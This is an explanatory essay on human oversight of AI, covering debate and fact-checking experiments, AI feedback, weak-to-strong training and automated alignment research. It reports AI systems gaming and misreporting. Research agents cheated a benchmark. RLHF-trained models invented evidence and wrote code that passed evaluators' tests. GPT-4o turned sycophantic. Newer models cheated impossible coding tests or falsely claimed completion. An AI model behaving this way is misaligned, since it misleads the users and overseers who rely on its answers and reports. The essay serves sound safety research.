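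Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Offering some of them a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and participants may have become more confident whenever they verified one. Misleading search results could also have contributed. Another ten people worked without any AI and scored 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 other participants. Ten people is a small group, but these results don't suggest that seeing GPT-4's answer helped.

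These results are much less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants outperformed their AI assistant. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment and found a possible explanation, which is that people answered the questions they already knew and copied the assistant on the rest. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and a repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern. Someone who knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100, and copies an assistant that is right 70% of the time on the rest, will get 79 right without evaluating any arguments.

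That benefit would shrink as models learned the things people know. The evidence for it is indirect, though, because harder questions may lead to longer conversations. The pattern was also absent from the reading comprehension half of the experiment, even though people outperformed the assistant there too.

### Which kinds of help work

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for cases where people could still improve on AI fact-checking. They asked raters to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of the raters on 80.6%. The researchers measured how sure the fact-checker was by running it 50 times and seeing how often it reached the same verdict. But on the 280 sentences where it was least sure, it was right on 60.5% and the human majority on 71.3%. Giving people those sentences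 and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping individual raters with the difficult sentences. Only one clearly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. In that one, raters saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict.

When the AI was right, raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict scored up to 86%, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did worse than unaided raters, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Google DeepMind had warned of this over-reliance in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), noting that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Showing raters a case for each side, as in a one-round debate, avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy. Raters may have ignored the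 arguments.

With a majority vote of raters who saw the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the comparison used unaided raters from an earlier round. By the final round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. The evidence no longer helped raters with the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Experiments on new raters can therefore lead to the wrong conclusions about how to help experienced ones.

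### From these experiments to stronger AI

An experiment in which debate fails is usually more informative than one in which it succeeds. If a human liar can win by being evasive, a more capable AI could presumably do the same under the same rules, whereas a win for the honest side may only mean that the liar wasn't good enough. Irving and Askell wanted to know how judges would cope with the best possible debaters, but they worried in 2019 that people may lie badly because they dislike it or lack practice, which would make debate look safer than it is.

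A failure can also be misleading if a stronger debater would have avoided it. In the computer science debate, for example, a stronger honest debater might have noticed what confused the judge. Obfuscated arguments are more worrying, because a stronger debater can also write longer and subtler ones.

Irving and Askell hoped experiments might show that one format would remain reliably better than another with future systems, even if nobody can say how accurate judges will be with those systems. They also expected findings about people to outlast particular training methods: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." Jain and colleagues' results weaken both hopes, because as their raters changed with practice, so did the best form of assistance.

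GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also far weaker than current models. Repeating the experiments with current models would show whether people still catch mistakes, but not how they would do against even stronger systems. All the experiments need questions with known answers, but debate is meant to settle questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Jobs and funding

The 2019 paper's title suggests a large demand for social scientists. Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, disputed this in a July 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Gates thought the paper described perhaps zero to two openings a year. In Gates's view, most social scientists would not qualify, because the work called for roughly a PhD in quantitative cognitive science and the ability to program and work alongside machine learning researchers.

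One reply, which Gates called a favourite criticism of the post, was that job openings don't measure how much work needs doing. Still, the experiments so far have not required many researchers. Seven people wrote up both studies by Recchia and colleagues. Gates's objection counts against the hiring claim, at least for now, but a shortage of jobs is no reason to think untested oversight methods work.

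The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since taken up much of the 2019 programme. Its research agenda *Cognitive Science* proposes studying ways to reduce systematic error in human ratings, such as giving more weight to confident raters, letting raters discuss their judgements first, or giving them more time. It also proposes experiments on oversight methods in which people stand in for AI systems that are not yet capable enough. One proposal is to test whether cross-examination helps, since more recent experiments have left it out. Another is to try "prover-estimator debate", a newer set of rules designed to avoid obfuscated arguments under certain conditions. Nobody had tested these rules empirically when AISI wrote the agenda.

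AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a fund launched in July 2025. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI announced the first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications. The fund as a whole has £27 million and supports mathematics, learning theory and economics as well as cognitive science.

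## Training without a theory of the human

Developers built useful assistants without waiting for experiments on judges. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). The model learned from demonstrations and comparisons by about 40 contractors. The formula for comparisons was the only part of the method that described how the contractors thought. People still preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model hadn't just learned one group's quirks, though it could have learned errors that both groups shared.

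### Replacing the rater

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements. The model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers using written principles, and rewrote them. After training on the rewritten answers, it used the principles to compare further pairs of answers, and the reward model learned from those comparisons. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

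This approach is attractive if you worry about biased raters. A developer can tell an AI judge to ignore a confident tone, and the judge can apply that instruction to millions of comparisons. Instead of making hurried choices between answers, people write a short document that they can discuss and revise.

Leading laboratories still use this idea. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution. In OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024), models learn the text of safety policies, and an AI judge given the relevant policy grades their answers. The method therefore needs no human-labelled answers.

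But a written principle doesn't help much if the AI judge applies it badly, and AI judges have biases of their own. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers, answers in a particular position, and the judge's own writing. Some judges have even rewarded answers consisting only of punctuation.

Replacing people also loses information, because people and AI systems make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about whether an AI system was lying or acting unsafely. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of the questions and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. But the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would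 have scored 78%. Pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini offered less room for improvement, because the two models' errors overlapped more.

Nobody has found a reliable way to get those extra points. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and raters. Even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. AI assistance didn't help either. Raters who saw Sonnet's three best candidate answers correctly answered 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned raters at random, so some of this difference may reflect who took part.

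### Learning more than the supervisor knows

AI feedback still needs a judge that can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) asks whether a model can learn the right lesson from a judge that often can't. People cannot yet practise supervising superhuman systems across the board, so the OpenAI researchers put a small model in the human's place:

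1. They trained a small model on correct labels and measured its accuracy. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labelled new examples, making mistakes, and a much larger model trained on those labels.
3. A second copy of the larger model trained on correct labels, to show what it could achieve with perfect supervision. This was the ceiling.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

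share recovered = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 76%, and the ceiling is 80%, the strong model recovers 16/20, or 0.8, of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A strong model that reproduced its supervisor's mistakes exactly would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The strong models usually did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when it trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. This is probably because GPT-4 already knew how to do most of these tasks and mainly learned from the labels which task to do.

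Results were much worse on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer. Ordinary training on weak labels recovered about 10% of the gap on this task.

Burns and colleagues also warn that human errors may be easier for a strong model to imitate than a weak model's errors. A future model will have been trained on a vast amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person is wrong. GPT-4 had no comparable ability to predict GPT-2's mistakes. In the example of raters who like a confident tone, the simple rule "prefer the assertive answer" would explain many of their labels. Centaur's success at predicting choices in psychology experiments suggests that large models can learn such patterns.

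*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) tested four training pipelines and found that the method can also fail when the strong model becomes confidently wrong on examples in the weak model's blind spots. Rewarding confidence therefore relies on the strong model being right when it disagrees with the weak one. The experiments suggest that variance in the strong model may serve as an early warning.

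### Dispensing with labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained models without any outside labels. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and in which the model can predict each label from the others. It then trains the model on those labels. This worked as well as training on correct labels for checking mathematics and judging truthfulness, and better than training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which answers were more helpful.

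This result is very encouraging for anyone who thinks human labels are the weak point, but the method works only for concepts the model already has. For example, internal consistency can't reveal that a particular person likes poems that mention the sun. The method also makes the normative assumption that the most coherent set of labels is the one people would want. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* raises a related concern that training on a model's own consensus can reinforce a wrong answer that was dominant at the start.

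### Handing over the research

AI agents now do some of the research on these methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem, using small open models as supervisor and student. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

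Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The method brought no statistically significant improvement in a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, though the researchers tested only one idea with a simple scoring method. Some agents also cheated, including one that found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the weak supervisor. The researchers disqualified such entries, and Anthropic concluded that "human oversight remains essential".

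The score of 0.97 also depends partly on human raters' judgments. The training data and part of the test data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human ratings of chatbot answers. On that part of the test, a perfect score means agreeing with the raters as well as a model trained directly on their ratings would. If the raters are biased towards a confident tone, the standard for a perfect score includes that bias.

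In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents design new training methods for small models to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and the gains carried over to a test they had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures that the researchers tackled, the agents' best method outperformed theirs, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, who could learn from their results while the researchers could not. The agents' score was also inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

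In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The training used about 2,400 examples, whereas Llama 2-Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, used over 1.4 million human comparisons.

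None of this work required a theory of human judgement, but people chose the ten failures. Chen and colleagues admit that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a test. Progress was also uneven. In runs that compared versions of the set-up on sycophancy, the full version closed less than a third of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts such tasks by how easy they are to evaluate. The easiest are "number-go-up" tasks, where a clear metric either improves or doesn't. Normal science, with its experiments and proofs, is harder. Conceptual research is hardest, because people can do little except think about whether an argument is right. The agents have so far succeeded mostly at number-go-up tasks. Carlsmith hopes that automating empirical work will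 produce better ways to evaluate the rest.

### The case for optimism

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and co-wrote several of these papers, thinks alignment looks solvable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike saying that developers "can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers can find and fix mistakes before moving to the next one.

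The article adds a second reason for optimism, which is that language models learn a good deal about human values from human text before alignment training begins. In 2019, it was unclear how anyone would teach those values to a system that learned by playing games against itself. The former AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that language models understand human values "fairly innately". This is Sutton's argument applied to psychology, since the models' knowledge of people came from general training rather than from researchers building it in.

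A model that understands what people value may not act on it, and Leike does not claim that the problem is solved. "We're still doing alignment 'on easy mode' since our models aren't really superhuman yet," he told Transformer. Geoffrey Irving, who now works at the research organisation Resolution, has a similar view but is more worried. According to Tom Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Irving thought the companies' plans might work but saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working through the transition to superhuman systems.

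### When models learn the rater's weaknesses

There is direct evidence that training on human approval can make a model better at fooling people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. The model answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs. The evaluators had three to ten minutes per answer, and the researchers knew which answers were correct.

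RLHF made the evaluators more likely to approve of answers but did not make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. Although the researchers had not asked the model to mislead anyone, on the reading task it learned to invent or select evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

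The experiment shows that a model can exploit people's limits without anyone having described those limits to it. More time or better tools might have helped the evaluators, so the result may not hold for every form of human feedback.

Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

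Before the release, the new model did well on the usual automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead. The testers' judgement was the only early warning of a problem that human ratings had helped cause. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to give more weight to testers' impressions, which are sensible fixes that don't need a model of human cognition.

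Newer models still have related problems. In *Ask Don't Tell*, published in April 2026, AISI found that how users phrase their input affects how sycophantic models are. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures from the companies' own reports. Both models date from spring 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

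### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

Bowkis and colleagues, at AISI, examine what happens when such systems do alignment research. Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test shows about a much more capable model. It applies even if the AI isn't plotting against anyone.

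Suppose an agent's research contains 100 errors, 90 of a kind that reviewers notice and 10 of a kind they don't. If developers train the agent on reviewers' approval, it learns to avoid the first kind. The research is now much better, but the reviewers catch none of the 10 remaining errors and may conclude there aren't any. Further training can also produce new errors that reviewers don't notice, because nothing penalises them.

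Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect hidden errors. Agents may make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being examined that it is in a test. They may produce more work than people can review carefully, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

The errors may also be correlated. Ten papers might each conclude that a new model is safe, each with a one in ten chance of being wrong. All ten will be wrong only once in ten billion cases if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they can only be wrong through an assumption they all share. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and some of these will be hard to spot. A commenter on the forum post *Scalable oversight at Resolution* makes the same complaint about automated alignment research, that correlated models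 leave no independent source of correction.

The disagreement with Leike is largely about whether developers can learn from failure. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o's update within days because users noticed the flattery and posted about it. But Bowkis and colleagues think a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Iteration works well when failures are visible and recoverable, but it's hard to know in advance whether the first serious failure of a superhuman system would be either.

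Bowkis and colleagues consider remedies that psychologists might help with, such as choosing and training judges more carefully, designing better interfaces and structuring deliberation. They call these measures "likely to be insufficient" because human judgement is fundamentally limited, and put more hope in two other approaches. One is to train agents on tasks people can check and learn to predict how that training will carry over to tasks people can't check. The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into easier ones.

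Neither approach is ready. If nobody can evaluate the hard task, there is no direct way to check that the training carried over to it. Existing forms of scalable oversight also lack a good way to combine correlated evidence, and some of the smaller judgements would remain difficult. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose experiments on how non-experts perform with different kinds of help. Their proposal supports the testing claim but gives little support to the claim that an AI needs a model of human cognition.

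### Five limits on human supervision

A second paper from AISI gives psychology a larger role. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), argue that human judgement matters at every stage of alignment training. People curate data, state preferences, audit finished systems and oversee them at work. Irving and Marie Buhl co-wrote both papers, so the two positions are evidently compatible. Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks:

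- people's judgements are biased and shift with the context
- people hold different values and argue about them
- people can pay attention to, and get through, only so much work
- people struggle to work out what would have happened otherwise
- people can't reliably check work that is beyond their own expertise

General methods already help with some of these problems. AI judges can read far more than people can, which eases the third problem. Weak-to-strong training is an attempt to get around the fifth, with mixed results so far. The first is harder, because a developer has to know about a bias before writing a principle against it. Voudouris and colleagues point out in an earlier workshop proposal that psychologists have documented many relevant biases, such as the way an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer. Researchers have rarely checked whether the same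 effects appear when people judge long, open-ended text. Such checks would be cheap compared with training a model, and AI judges could then apply the findings.

More computation helps least with the second bottleneck, which is deciding what a model should be trained to do. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want comfort after a bad decision and the other half want to be told it was bad. A better reward model will predict more accurately what each user wants, but someone still has to decide whether the chatbot should give people the answer they want.
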